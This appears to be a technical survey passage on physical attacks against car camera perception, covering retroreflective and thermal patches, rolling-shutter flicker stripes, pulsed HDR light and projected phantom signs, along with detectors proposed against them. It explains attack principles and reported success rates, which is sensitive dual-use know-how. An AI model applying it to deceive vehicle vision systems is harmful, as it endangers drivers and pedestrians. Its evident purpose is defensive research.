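Tsuruoka and colleagues propose DPR Shield, a defence that puts one polarising filter on the headlights and another, turned by 90°, on the camera. According to them, a retroreflective patch sends the headlight beam back with its polarisation unchanged, so the camera's filter blocks it. The rest of the sign scatters the beam and scrambles its polarisation, so some of that light gets through.

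They tested this with a stationary camera 15 metres in front of the signs, and separately tried a filter on the camera alone:

| Attack success rate | Stop sign, single-stage | Stop sign, two-stage | 65 mph sign, single-stage | 65 mph sign, two-stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Camera filter only | 89% | 4% | 100% | 100% |
| Crossed filters | 0% | 0% | 0% | 25% |

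The models read every unaltered sign correctly with the crossed filters in place. For the stop sign with a single filter, the paper's text and table are inconsistent about which system had the 89% and which the 4%. PatchCleanser, the masking defence, did far worse than the crossed filters. The attack still succeeded on every patched sign, and the defence made the classifier misread every unaltered stop sign.

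DPR Shield clearly helped, but the explanation of why it works is doubtful. The explanation depends on a patch returning the beam and a road sign scattering it, but road signs are retroreflective too, so the contrast is less clear than it needs to be. There is also evidence that prisms do not preserve polarisation.

That evidence comes from NASA engineers who wanted to photograph reflective markers on shiny space structures without glare. *Polarization and Color Filtering Applied to Enhance Photogrammetric Measurements of Reflective Surfaces* (Wells, Jones and Danehy) reports that glass beads preserve the direction in which polarised light vibrates, whereas tape with tiny prisms scrambles it. The engineers used crossed filters for the opposite purpose, to block the glare and keep the light from the prism tape.

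Thorlabs' *Polarization Change After Propagation Through a Prism Retroreflector* shows that a single large prism turns linearly polarised light into elliptically polarised light, whose direction of vibration traces an ellipse. This happens because the light bounces off three faces before it returns, and each bounce delays part of the wave. The shape of the ellipse depends on which of the prism's six sections the light entered. A camera pixel that covers many tiny prisms adds together light with all these polarisations.

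The material of the patch should therefore make a large difference. Crossed filters should turn a glass-bead patch dark, and Tsuruoka and colleagues saw this happen. A dark patch has little contrast on a red stop sign and did no harm there, but it stands out on a white speed limit sign, which may be why a quarter of the attacks on the two-stage system still worked.

With a prism patch, the filters may mostly be dimming the picture. The headlight filter removes half the beam, and the camera filter removes half of the scrambled light that comes back. The remaining quarter may be dim enough to turn an overexposed white rectangle back into a red one. A simple control would be to turn the camera filter parallel to the headlight filter. If prisms scramble the light completely, the patch should look equally bright in both positions and the defence should work equally well. Tsuruoka and colleagues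 did not report this test.

The filters also halve the headlight beam available to drivers and the light that reaches the camera from everything else in the scene. Tsuruoka and colleagues suggest that brighter headlights could make up for some of this, but they tested recognition with the filters only at 15 metres. They also did not establish whether an attacker who knows about the filters could combine materials to get past them.

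A car could use the same hardware to raise an alarm, for example by comparing an image taken with crossed filters to one taken with parallel filters. A glass-bead patch on a sign made of prism sheeting would darken far more than the sign around it when the filters are crossed. If the patch and sign both use prisms, the comparison would show little difference between them.

Changing the headlight level would work for both materials. Subtracting an image taken with dimmed headlights from one taken at full power removes the ambient light and leaves only light from the headlights. A patch that returns five times as much light as the sheeting around it would then stand out, even if the two match perfectly by day. The attack depends on this uneven brightness, so an attacker could not easily remove it. But the images must not be overexposed, and new sheeting on a worn sign would look similar. Neither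 alarm appears to have a published test.

### Telling a printed patch from the surface around it

An ordinary printed patch has no special response to headlights, so a detector has to recognise its material. Few studies appear to have directly tested whether spectrum, gloss or heat can reveal adversarial patches, and the closest evidence comes from work on other problems.

Two materials can look the same to a camera and still reflect different wavelengths. In an invented example, a camera's red channel adds together the light from two halves of the red part of the spectrum. A sign reflects 70 units in each half, and the ink on a sticker reflects 90 in one and 50 in the other. Both total 140, so an ordinary camera records no difference, while a multispectral camera with a separate filter for each half would measure a difference of 20 units in each. Fading, dirt and repairs also change a sign's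 spectrum, so setting a detection threshold would require measurements from many old signs.

Polarisation depends strongly on material and texture, and researchers have used this to distinguish real faces from pictures and masks. *Face Anti-Spoofing by Learning Polarization Cues in a Real-World Scenario* (2020) compared real faces with screens, photographs, paper prints and masks made of silicone and rubber. Rubber was easy to tell from skin. Prints on plain A4 paper were harder to tell from skin than prints on photo paper, and the measurements of the A4 prints overlapped completely with those of real faces.

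Stickers may be hard to find by their shine. A simple polarisation measurement could not separate skin from paper, even though they are very different materials. A plastic sticker is a closer match to the plastic film of a road sign, and an attacker can choose the sticker's finish.

**Heat.** A thermal camera records the long-wave infrared radiation that objects give off because they are warm, which is different from the near-infrared light that reaches an unfiltered colour camera. The Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the total power that each square metre of a surface emits:

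$$j = \epsilon\sigma T^4$$

Here $T$ is the absolute temperature, $\sigma$ is a constant, and $\epsilon$ is the emissivity, which runs from 0 for a surface that emits nothing to 1 for a perfect emitter. Bare aluminium foil has an emissivity of about 0.04 and rubber about 0.9, so foil looks much colder than rubber to a thermal camera when both are at the same temperature. Most paints, papers and plastics have emissivities close to 0.9, so a thin vinyl sticker that has reached the temperature of the sign beneath it may be almost invisible in a thermal image.

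### Patches designed for thermal cameras

An attacker can also choose materials for their effect on both visible and thermal cameras. In *MEC-Patch*, Huang, Nie and colleagues (2026) designed patches to hide vehicles from systems that combine the two kinds of image. Each patch is a disc divided like a dartboard, and a search program chooses one of 26 industrial materials for each section. Some of these materials look alike but emit different amounts of heat. For example, two nearly black aluminium finishes have emissivities of 0.55 and 0.82.

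The patches covered up to 30% of the box around a vehicle. Their success rate ranged from 64% to 86% against five object detectors on three sets of images. In simulated snow, desert and city night scenes, it was 54% to 59%, compared with about 1% for random patches. When Huang and colleagues replaced the material properties with arbitrary thermal brightness values, the success rate against one detector on infrared images fell from 77% to 17%.

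All these results come from simulated patches in computer-processed images, and the simulation probably exaggerates the thermal contrast because it includes the heat each material emits but not the heat the material reflects from its surroundings. Poor emitters are good reflectors, so reflected heat partly brightens the areas that emission alone would leave dark. For objects at 300 kelvin (27 °C), emission alone gives a difference of about 395 watts per square metre between rubber and foil. If the surroundings are at 290 kelvin, reflection reduces the difference to about 50 watts per square metre, or an eighth. The contrast would be larger under a clear, cold sky.

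MEC-Patch shows that adding a thermal camera is not enough to make recognition safe. It is weaker evidence against a detector of suspicious materials, because the attack relies on sharp thermal patterns that have no counterpart in the visible image. This mismatch, such as a car door that is plain in the visible image and chequered in the thermal one, is itself a physical signature. Huang and colleagues did not test such a detector, and a test would have to include chrome trim, bare metal repairs and warm engine parts, which can also look very different in the two images.

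## Detecting flickering light by the stripes it leaves

Light that flickers too fast to see leaves stripes in a rolling-shutter image, and a detector can predict their height and strength. *Invisible Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that both Tesla and Baidu's Apollo self-driving system use rolling-shutter cameras.

### From flicker to stripes

If each row starts $t_r$ seconds after the row above it and the light repeats $f$ times a second, one cycle of the light lasts $1/f$ seconds, and the camera starts $1/(f t_r)$ rows in that time. That is the height of one bright stripe and one dark stripe together:

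$$P = \frac{1}{f\,t_r}$$

*SEOYUN* (2026), which proposes flickering light as one way to stop AI glasses from reading exam papers, gives the same formula. For a 1 kHz flicker and 15 microseconds per row,

$$P = \frac{1}{1000 \times 0.000015} \approx 67 \text{ rows}$$

A nearby sign 150 rows high would show just over two cycles, and a distant one 50 rows high would show three quarters of a cycle. A lamp that flickers 100 times a second, as many do on European mains power, produces stripes with a period of 667 rows, which would look like gentle shading from top to bottom on either sign.

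Longer exposures generally weaken the stripes. If the light rises and falls smoothly as a sine wave, an exposure of $t_e$ reduces the contrast of the stripes to this fraction:

$$\left|\frac{\sin(\pi f t_e)}{\pi f t_e}\right|$$

| Exposure time | Cycles of a 1 kHz flicker | Stripe contrast kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4000 s | 0.25 | 90% |
| 1/2000 s | 0.5 | 64% |
| 1/1000 s | 1 | 0% |
| 1/750 s | 1.33 | 21% |
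| 1/250 s | 4 | 0% |

The stripes vanish when the exposure lasts a whole number of flicker cycles and reappear faintly at exposures in between. A lamp that switches abruptly on and off produces a mixture of frequencies, and the exposure weakens each one by a different amount. Steady daylight on the sign makes the stripes from all these frequencies fainter.

In *Invisible Perturbations*, Sayles, Hooda and colleagues (2020) introduced the idea of using the effect to fool image classifiers. They lit a coffee mug with coloured LEDs, and a classifier labelled it "perfume" in 84% of images taken from different positions at an exposure of 1/2000 s. The attack worked well at exposures of 1/750 s or shorter and stopped working above 1/250 s.

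### Keeping the stripes on a sign

The attack is harder to carry out when the camera is in a car approaching a sign than when it is viewing a mug on a table. The stripes drift through the picture unless the flicker matches the camera's frame rate, and the sign moves and grows in the picture as the car approaches. In road tests by Guo and colleagues, the original form of the attack caused errors in 54.5% of frames, but the predicted label kept changing.

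GhostStripe adjusts the flicker as the car approaches so that the stripes stay in the same place on the sign. One version needs no access to the car, but the attacker cannot choose which wrong label the classifier gives. It caused errors in 73% to 82% of frames on average, depending on how much the attacker knew about the classifier. The other version requires a sensor clipped to the camera's power wire, which goes beyond the usual assumption that the attacker can change only the scene. It produced the label the attacker wanted in about 83% of frames. Most test drives were at about 10 km/h, although tests at up to 30 km/h showed no clear effect of speed.

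### How GhostBuster finds the stripes

Guo and colleagues also built a software defence called GhostBuster, which checks each sign before the classifier sees it. Its detector has four steps:

1. Crop the sign and convert it to YUV, a format that stores brightness (Y) separately from two colour values (U and V). Keep only U and V.
2. Compare each pixel with its neighbour in the next row, once going down the image and once going up, and mark every pixel where the value rises. Two colour values and two directions give four black-and-white images.
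3. Look for rows in which nearly all the pixels are marked. The threshold is 0.85, which in effect means that about 85% of the row changes in the same direction.
4. Ignore the top and bottom 20% of the sign, where long horizontal borders can look like stripes. Flag the sign if the remaining rows found in the four images add up to more than 10% of the image's height.

On a sign 100 rows high, for example, the detector raises an alarm only if it counts more than ten such rows. If one coloured stripe fades into the next over six rows, and both U and V change, it counts six for each channel, or 12 in total.

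The method works because a stripe crosses the whole sign, while the edge of a letter changes the colour in only part of a row. Random noise makes the value rise in about half the pixels in a row, well short of the 85% threshold. Noise is more likely to reach the threshold when the sign is very small. In a row of ten pixels, noise alone would make the value rise in nine or more about 1% of the time.

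The detector ignores the size of each change, so it can pick up faint stripes. It may also react to harmless shading if the colour changes steadily from top to bottom.

### Detection on synthetic and real images

To set the detector's parameters, Guo and colleagues collected 400 clean images of signs from their outdoor test site and made 400 attacked ones by adding simulated stripes. They varied the exposure, the size of the sign and the number of stripes. They used 60% of the images for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing, then tested again on images from the real drives. For comparison, they trained a small neural network to do the same job.

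| Detector | Synthetic attacks flagged | Clean images flagged, synthetic test | Real attacks flagged | Clean images flagged, real test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GhostBuster's stripe rule | 96.6% | 0% | 95.9% | 1.5% |
| Neural network | 100% | 0% | 73.8% | 0% |

The neural network was perfect on simulated stripes but missed a quarter of the real ones. The stripe rule did less than one percentage point worse on real stripes than on simulated ones. This is good evidence for building the detector around how the shutter works, at least when real attack images are scarce.

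The false positive rate is less certain because the clean images came from the same test site as those used to set the parameters, and the paper does not report how many real images the test included. A rate of 1.5% per image would also be too high if a single frame could trigger an alarm, since a car takes dozens of frames of every sign it passes.

### Restoring the sign

When GhostBuster flags a sign, a second program tries to remove the stripes. It uses CycleGAN, a method that trains one network to turn striped signs into clean ones and another to do the reverse. Training penalises the networks if an image that passes through both comes out changed, which helps preserve the shape of the sign. The method does not need photographs of the same sign with and without stripes.

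The classifier had misread all of the real attacked images, and it read 70.8% of them correctly after restoration. It read every clean image correctly after the same treatment, so a false alarm should do little harm to recognition. If detection and restoration fail independently, GhostBuster would correct about 68% of misread images ($0.959 \times 0.708$).

Results for whole drives were more modest. With GhostBuster running, the classifier made no errors in 5.8% of trials, misread fewer than 10% of frames in 27.4%, and misread fewer than 20% in 52.9%. A restored sign may look clean and still be misread, so a car should not treat restoration as proof that the danger has passed. Guo and colleagues suggest alerting the driver and relying on the restored sign only until the driver takes over.

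GhostBuster is fast enough to use in a car. On an Nvidia Jetson AGX Orin, a computer used in autonomous vehicles, detection took 7.7 milliseconds on average and restoration took another 16.7. The total of 24.4 milliseconds fits within the 33 milliseconds between frames at 30 frames per second.

### Comparing successive frames

Flicker is hard to detect by comparing each frame with the previous one, because traffic video changes a lot between frames anyway. Köhler, Lovisotto and colleagues (2021), in *They See Me Rollin'*, studied attacks that shine a flickering laser straight into the camera, which puts stripes across the entire picture. They added recorded stripes to driving videos and measured the similarity of successive frames in several standard ways. With the threshold set to allow no false positives, one measure detected every attack that blinded the camera but only 6.55% of the stripe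 attacks.

They got much better results with a detector that reuses the first layer of an object detection network. It classified 98.8% to 99.6% of 3,560 test frames correctly and added almost no computing time. But the stripes in these frames were also added digitally, and accuracy can be much lower on real stripes, as it was for the neural network tested against GhostStripe.

Guo and colleagues tried checking the labels instead of the pixels. They measured the entropy of the labels over 45 frames, or 1.5 seconds:

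$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of frames with label $i$. The entropy is 0 if the label never changes and 1 if two labels each appear half the time. A threshold that raised false alarms in fewer than 0.2% of attack-free sequences missed 73% of attacks by the version of GhostStripe that chooses the label. Allowing 5.3% false alarms reduced the misses to 30%. The check almost always caught the older attacks, because their drifting stripes made the label change often.

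Measuring the stripes over several frames might work better. An ordinary lamp flickers at a fixed frequency, so its stripes have a fixed height in the picture. As a sign grows from 50 to 150 rows, the stripes from a 1 kHz lamp go from covering it with three quarters of a cycle to more than two. GhostStripe has to stretch its pattern as the sign grows to keep the same stripes on it. If the stripes grow in proportion to the sign, the light is probably tracking the car, which a street lamp does not do. If the attacker stops adjusting the flicker, the labels become less stable and the entropy check becomes more useful. Nobody appears to have tested the two checks together.

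### Changing how the camera samples time

Other options change the exposure or the sensor:

| Measurement | What flicker would look like | Tested as a defence? |
|---|---|---|
| Two exposure lengths | Strong stripes in the short exposure, weak ones in the long exposure | In simulation against pulsed light, but apparently not against stripes |
| Random row order | Bright and dark rows scattered over the image | In simulation only |
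| Global shutter | The whole sign changes brightness or colour between frames | Discussed but apparently not tested |
| Event camera | Regular brightness changes at the flicker frequency | Apparently not |

Comparing two exposure lengths is the most practical choice, because many car cameras already take both. Suppose a 1 kHz lamp supplies half the light on a sign. Its flicker makes the brightness of the rows vary by up to 45% above and below average in a 1/4000 s exposure, but causes no variation in a 1/250 s exposure. Dividing the short exposure by the long one would cancel the sign's design and leave the stripes. The software would first have to align the two images, since the car moves between them.

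Using long exposures all the time is less attractive because, as Guo and colleagues note, moving vehicles usually need exposures shorter than 1/500 s to avoid motion blur. At 1/500 s, GhostStripe still worked in the laboratory at distances equivalent to less than 17.5 metres on the road.

A global shutter exposes every row at once, so it removes the stripes that these attacks rely on. But Köhler and colleagues point out that a laser aimed at the lens could still blind the camera. An event camera's pixels register changes in brightness as they happen rather than once per frame, so it could measure a lamp's flicker frequency directly, but most cars would need to add one as an extra sensor.

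Defenders can also create stripes deliberately. *RollingEvidence* (2025) puts stripe patterns into a video during recording to help show that the video is authentic. This protects the recording against later manipulation but does not detect a false light in the scene.

### Separating harmless flicker

LED lamps often dim by switching on and off quickly, which can also leave stripes. LED headlights, tail lights and street lamps may flicker, depending on their electronics. Many electronic signs light their LEDs a few rows at a time. *RIFLE* (2025), which presents a method for removing such stripes from photographs of displays, reports that the stripes are usually straight and grey in everyday cases but can be coloured or curved under unusual exposure settings.

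Guo and colleagues surveyed an urban area and saw no stripes from street lamps on traffic signs, but they accept that flickering lamps could cause false alarms. They do not report a test with such lamps.

Colour helps separate the two cases, but GhostBuster's U and V values are not enough because they change with brightness as well as hue. Suppose the red background of a stop sign has red, green and blue values of 150, 30 and 40, which gives a V of about 73. If a white lamp dims and all three values fall by a fifth, V falls to 58. The detector could therefore misclassify a grey stripe on a red sign as a coloured one.

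The ratio of red to green would be a better measure here because it stays at 5 to 1. GhostStripe varies its red, green and blue LEDs separately, which changes the ratio. A white lamp can also change the ratio slightly when the other light on the sign has a different colour.

The area the stripes cover also helps distinguish an attack from ordinary flickering light. A street lamp lights the pole, the road and nearby walls, so its stripes should continue beyond the sign at the same height and spacing. GhostStripe's lamp is close to the sign and aimed at it, so its stripes should stop near the sign's edge. The stripes on an electronic speed-limit sign also stop at its edge, but they appear only on the lit LEDs.

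The car's own headlights are easier to handle because the manufacturer knows how fast they flicker, so software can calculate the expected stripe height and ignore matching stripes. The detector would then need another way to catch an attacker who copied the headlights' frequency.

Many newer camera sensors have a mode that reduces LED flicker, often by using longer exposures. This mode should reduce false alarms, but it can weaken the stripes that a detector needs, so developers should test the detector with the mode on.

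*DynOLAT* (2026), a paper on studio lighting, found that video compression often smoothed the boundary between bright and dark areas in rolling-shutter frames, so a stripe detector, like a speckle detector, should use images from before compression. The paper also found that simple brightness thresholds failed when a lamp shone towards the camera.

### Pulsed light and merged exposures

A high-dynamic-range (HDR) camera records detail in both bright and dark parts of a scene. Many do this by taking several exposures in quick succession and merging them. The short exposures preserve detail in bright areas, and the long ones collect enough light from dark areas. This works only if the lighting stays roughly constant throughout the sequence.

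Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Attack*, showed in September 2026 that pulsed light can exploit this assumption. Their attack, FLASH, is closer to blinding a camera than to changing what a sign appears to say. It aims a pulsed light at the camera so that some exposures receive more of it than others. To merge the exposures, the software may divide each one by its exposure time and take a weighted average. If the attacker adds $E_f$ to exposure $k$, the estimated brightness becomes

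$$\hat{E}' = \hat{E} + \frac{w_k}{\sum_j w_j}E_f$$

where $\hat{E}$ is the estimate without the attack and $w_j$ is the weight of exposure $j$. Suppose three equally weighted exposures should all give a brightness of 100, but a pulse raises the long one to 400. The merged value doubles to 200. The camera may then darken the picture to compensate, so adding light to the scene can make the final image darker. Alternatively, the pulse may overexpose the long image so badly that the software discards it, leaving too little information about the dark areas.

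The effect varied between cameras. Domeke and colleagues compared FLASH with a continuous light of the same measured strength. Under FLASH, 50.0% of frames from an iPhone 16 Pro and 33.7% of frames from a Wyze security camera were at least 80% darker. The timing of the flashes clearly mattered on the Wyze camera. FLASH lowered the median brightness from 11.2 to 9.0, while randomly timed flashes raised it to 81.5 and a continuous light raised it to 68.2.

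Several other cameras mostly produced brighter images. One camera that did not merge exposures for HDR was also affected, with at least 27% of its frames darkened by 50% or more, though few by as much as 80%. Some of the effect may therefore come from automatic brightness control rather than HDR.

The test on a driving system was narrower. The car was parked, and the light was close to a comma 3X, a device that runs the OpenPilot driver-assistance software. The area around a traffic cone was at least 50% darker in 23% of frames, but a speed-limit sign and a pedestrian became brighter. In simulation, the effect dropped sharply beyond about ten metres and was small in daylight.

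The same mismatch between exposures can reveal the attack. Domeke and colleagues tested a defence in which software compares the brightness of each exposure with a clean or recent reference. If one exposure differs too much, the software leaves it out and merges the rest.

The tests used simulated night scenes with three exposures. The software rejected the affected exposure in all 756 cases and rejected no clean exposures. The median brightness error in the final image fell from 60.46% to 12.60%. The prototype added about 109 milliseconds per merged image, which is too slow for video at 30 frames per second, although the code was not optimised.

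The perfect detection score comes from an easy test, in which the simulated attack affected only the long exposure and the software had a reference for normal brightness. A real pulse could affect two exposures, and a passing headlight could make a clean exposure look attacked. Rejecting that exposure could hide a pedestrian in a dark part of the scene. Domeke and colleagues also suggest varying the camera's timing at random, but did not test this.

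Sensors that capture bright and dark detail at the same time avoid most of this weakness, because the lighting has little time to change between measurements. In cameras that take exposures one after another, the detector has to run before the camera merges them, since the finished image no longer contains the separate exposures. Most commercial cameras do not give outside software access to the separate exposures, so the manufacturer would probably have to build in the detector.

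## Detecting projected images and screens

A projector or screen can alter a real sign or show a camera an object that isn't there. In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) added a stop sign to an advertisement on a digital billboard for 125 milliseconds, and a Tesla on Autopilot stopped in the middle of the road. They also projected a picture of a pedestrian onto a closed road, and the car braked from 18 to 14 mph, although its radar and ultrasonic sensors had nothing solid to detect. The researchers suspect that the car follows a "better safe than sorry" policy and acts on what the camera detects even when the other sensors don't confirm it.

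These phantoms are ordinary pictures of objects such as stop signs, so they contain no strange pattern for an image-based defence to find. A detector has to work out whether a real object is there.

A depth sensor helps with the pedestrian but much less with the sign, because a billboard or wall is solid and really is at the distance the sensor reports. Attackers can also target the depth sensor. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) describes a coordinated attack that makes a camera and a LiDAR, which measures distance with laser pulses, report the same false object.

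### A projector can only add light

Because the attacker's light $L$ cannot be negative, the value of each pixel on a projected image lies between two limits:

$$\sum_{\lambda} R\,A\,S_k \;\le\; I_k \;\le\; \sum_{\lambda} R\,(A+L_{\max})\,S_k$$

The lower limit is the surface under ambient light alone, and the upper limit is the same surface with the projector at full power. On a plain wall under white light, the greatest possible contrast between the lightest and darkest parts of the picture is

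$$C = \frac{A+L_{\max}}{A} = 1+\frac{L_{\max}}{A}$$

A printed sign's contrast doesn't depend on the brightness of the ambient light. If the white paint reflects 80% of the light and the black paint 5%, the contrast is 16 to 1 at both noon and dusk, because both paints receive the same light. To match that contrast on a plain wall, a projector has to deliver 15 times the ambient light.

The projector in *SLAP* put about 800 lux of white light on a stop sign. That much light on a plain wall would give these contrasts:

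| Ambient light | Contrast with 800 lux from a projector | Projector light needed for 16 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 lux, a lit street at night | 81 to 1 | 150 lux |
| 120 lux, near sunset | 7.7 to 1 | 1,800 lux |
| 600 lux | 2.3 to 1 | 9,000 lux |
| 18,000 lux, a sunny day | 1.04 to 1 | 270,000 lux |

In sunshine, the projector can raise a pixel value of 150 to only about 157. *PHANTOM* (2025) accordingly describes projected phantoms as a night-time attack. It instead proposes anamorphic pictures, which look right only from a particular viewpoint, and reports that they work in varied lighting.

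A projector can only add light, so it alone cannot have produced the black digits of a speed-limit sign if they are darker than the bare wall next to them. If the digits are exactly as bright as the wall, the sign is suspicious. This check needs a patch of the same surface in the same light, which is easy to find on a concrete wall but hard to find on a tree.

This does not work for screens. The brightness of a screen's pixels is $E + R_sA$, where $E$ is the light the screen emits and $R_s$ is the low reflectance of its dark panel. Because $R_s is low, black areas of the screen can be darker than the wall behind it, and outdoor LED billboards are bright enough to read in sunshine. By day, screens and printed pictures are therefore a greater concern than projectors.

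### How automatic exposure hides added light

Cameras shorten their exposure in bright scenes, which hides much of the change in brightness. In *SLAP*, the light on the sign rose fivefold, from 120 to 600 lux, but the camera cut its exposure from 33 to 9 milliseconds, so the product of light and exposure time rose by only 36%.

Suppose a wall has a pixel value of 60 and a projector makes part of it four times as bright. At the same exposure, that part would read 240. If the camera halves its exposure, the projected area reads 120 and the rest of the wall drops to 30. Software that compares this frame with one taken before the projection would measure only a doubling of brightness in the projected area and a darkening of the rest of the wall. Dividing both values by the relative exposure, 0.5, restores 240 and 60.

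In the *SLAP* tests, the camera also needed several frames to adjust after the projected colour changed. A phantom that lasts 125 milliseconds covers about four frames at 30 frames per second, so it may disappear before the exposure settles. A detector that compares frames should therefore use each frame's raw sensor values, exposure time and gain, not an average over the last second.

Comparing the brightness of the digits with that of the wall in a single frame avoids the problem, because the same exposure applies to both. But many cameras brighten dark areas of the picture separately, which changes the ratio between the two and is another reason to use raw values.

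### Texture, flatness and pixels

The surface behind a projection shows through because its reflectance multiplies all the light that falls on it. If bricks reflect 50% and the mortar between them 30%, the mortar will be 60% as bright as the bricks wherever the projector lights both equally. A white area of a projected sign will therefore have darker lines where the mortar is.

A moving camera can also show that a figure is flat. The head and feet of a real pedestrian 10 metres away are the same distance from the camera. When the car drives one metre closer, every part of the pedestrian moves 11% farther from the point in the image that the car is heading towards. If the pedestrian is instead projected onto the road, with feet 10 metres away and head 30 metres away, the feet move 11% farther from that point but the head only 3.4%.

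Real signs are flat too, so a detector has to compare how much a sign and its background grow in the image as the car approaches. When the car moves one metre closer, a sign on a post 20 metres away grows by 5.3%, while a building 60 metres away grows by 1.7%. A phantom sign projected on the building also grows by 1.7%. A real sign bolted to the building would too, so matching growth is evidence of a phantom only where a sign should stand on its own post.

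Screens have a regular grid of pixels, but whether a car camera can record it depends on the spacing. An LED billboard might have its lights 10 mm apart. At a distance of 20 metres, a 6 mm lens would image them 3 µm apart, the width of one pixel on the sensor used in earlier examples. When two grids have nearly the same spacing, as the images of the lights and the sensor's pixels do here, they produce broad bands called moiré. The bands would be about 20 pixels wide at 19 metres and 10 pixels wide at 18 metres. Printed texture would not change this way as the car approaches.

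A 42-inch television has pixels about 0.5 mm apart. At 10 metres, they would be a tenth of a sensor pixel apart in the image, which is far too close to produce useful moiré. Moiré is therefore more promising for detecting billboards, whose pixels are farther apart, than for detecting televisions, though lens blur will weaken it in both cases.

A display's refresh cycle can also leave traces. LED billboards may produce the same kind of stripes as flickering lamps. Some projectors show red, green and blue in quick succession, so a short exposure can record one colour and miss another. LCD projectors normally show all three at once, so they would not leave this trace.

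### GhostBusters

Nassi and colleagues combined several of these clues in a detector called GhostBusters, which is unrelated to the stripe detector GhostBuster. GhostBusters uses only the car's camera and runs after a sign detector has found something that looks like a sign.

Four small neural networks each examine a different version of the image:

- **Context** receives the area around the sign with the sign itself blanked out, and judges whether a sign belongs there.
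- **Surface** receives a close colour crop of the sign, where bricks or leaves may show through.
- **Light** receives the same crop with each pixel reduced to the highest of its red, green and blue values.
- **Depth** receives the optical flow, a map of how far and in which direction each part of the picture moved between two frames.

Each of the four networks passes the numbers from its second-to-last layer to a fifth network, which combines them into a decision. These numbers contain more detail than a yes or no. The first version of *Phantom of the ADAS*, from January 2020, had no depth network.

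The team recorded real signs while driving around a city at night, then recorded 40 types of sign projected onto nine surfaces. They used 20,432 images for training and 5,108 for testing. The test images included some surfaces that were not in the training set.

The team's patent application, *Methods for Detecting Phantom Projection Attacks Against Computer Vision Algorithms* (2023), gives the share of phantoms that different combinations caught at a threshold with no false alarms:

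| Networks used | Phantoms flagged |
|---|---|
| Depth | 15.0% |
| Surface | 79.6% |
| Surface and light | 0% |
| Light and depth | 98.5% |
| Context and surface | 98.6% |
| Context, surface and light | 66.7% |
| Surface and depth | 99.0% |
| Surface, light and depth | 99.3% |
| All four | 99.4% |
| One ordinary network instead | 90.6% |

The full system did best, but surface and depth together were almost as good. The odd results for some combinations come from the strict threshold, which requires a phantom to score above every real sign in the test. One real sign with an extreme score can therefore reduce the detection rate to zero, which probably explains why adding light to surface made the result worse. The comparison with an ordinary network is also uncertain, because the team has published a figure of 97.6% for that network elsewhere.

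The team chose the threshold using the test images, which partly explains why there were no false alarms. Even if all 5,108 test images had shown real signs, finding no false alarms would be compatible with an actual false-alarm rate of about 0.06%. The uncertainty is larger than this calculation suggests because many frames come from the same drives.

GhostBusters also reduced the share of phantoms that seven sign detectors accepted from between 81% and 99.7% to less than 1% on average. It took 1.2 milliseconds per sign on a desktop graphics processor, so speed should not be an obstacle.

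Only part of this detector relies on physics. The depth component uses the geometry of a moving camera. The surface and light networks learn from examples to recognize effects that have a physical cause. The light network does not receive the exposure time or the ambient light level, so it cannot directly apply the added-light limit. The context component uses no physics, and would reject a sign on a tree trunk whether it was projected, printed or painted.

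The main gap is in the dataset, which contains only projected phantoms even though the team also demonstrated attacks with billboards. A billboard has no wall texture showing through its image and can display very dark blacks, so the results don't show how well GhostBusters would detect one. The real signs and the phantoms were also recorded on separate drives, and differences between the locations may have made the signs and phantoms easier to tell apart. A better test would record each location with and without a phantom, and include electronic speed-limit signs.

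A later detector, from Lin, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *PhaDe*, also targets phantoms shown to autonomous vehicles.

### Projections onto a real sign

When a projector alters a real stop sign, only the light is wrong. The other three clues that GhostBusters uses become less useful because the sign is in the right place, has the right surface and moves as a sign should.

In *SLAP*, the attack's success depended heavily on ambient light. The table shows the share of frames in which each model missed the stop sign when the attacker designed the pattern for that model. YOLOv3 and Mask R-CNN search a whole picture for objects, while the other two classify a cropped sign.

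| Ambient light | YOLOv3 | Mask R-CNN | GTSRB-CNN | LISA-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 lux | 100% | 97.1% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 300 lux | 96.5% | 14.0% | 48.0% | 100% |
| 600 lux | 17.8% | 0.4% | 7.2% | 57.5% |

At 600 lux of ambient light, the projector could still more than double the light on the sign, but the attack mostly failed against three of the four models. The fourth, LISA-CNN, still missed the sign in more than half of the frames, so a defender can't rely on the same ambient-light cut-off for every model.

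The paper tested three defences on the two classifiers, and none checked for a physical signature. SentiNet finds the part of an image that most influences the classifier, pastes it onto other images and checks whether their labels change. This works for small patches, but the projection covered the whole sign and passed the check in at least 93% of frames. Randomly resizing and padding the image did not help either, and at 600 lux it raised the share of frames in which GTSRB-CNN missed the sign from 13% to 51%.

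Training the classifiers on altered images worked much better. At 120 lux, it reduced the attack's success rate from almost 100% to 20% for GTSRB-CNN and to 0.06% for LISA-CNN, and lowered accuracy on normal images by less than 0.4 percentage points. The attacker had not redesigned the pattern for the retrained classifiers, which would probably raise the success rates.

Because a stop sign has a known design, software could check it for projected light. Dividing the recorded colours by those of a clean sign would give an estimate of the light falling on each part. Sunlight and headlights usually vary smoothly across a sign. A shadow has a sharp edge but darkens red, green and blue by similar amounts. A projected pattern would leave patches of differently coloured light, none darker than it would be under the ambient light alone. Fading and dirt would complicate the comparison, and nobody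 appears to have tested this check.

The success of Gnanasambandam and colleagues' projector attack depended heavily on the surface. The attack worked in 31 of 64 attempts on four objects, including all 16 on a cardigan but only three of 16 on a teddy bear. The researchers suggested two defences but did not test them. One is to light the scene so that an object's key features are close to the maximum brightness the camera can record, which leaves the projector little room to brighten them. This might suit a warehouse but not a road. The other is to light the object constantly with known patterns, a form of active probing.

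### Sending out light and checking the reflection

PyCRA illustrates active probing. It protects sensors, such as radar, that send out a signal and measure what comes back. PyCRA switches the signal off at random moments. A genuine reflection then stops, but an attacker transmitting a false one needs time to notice and stop too, so anything the sensor receives during the silence is evidence of an attack. The check fails if the attacker can react before the sensor takes its next reading.

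A radar also can't measure its surroundings while it is switched off, so switching it off often or for long periods can make a vehicle harder to control. Shoukry, Martin and colleagues (2016) extended the approach in *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* to help a system recover from an attack as well as detect it.

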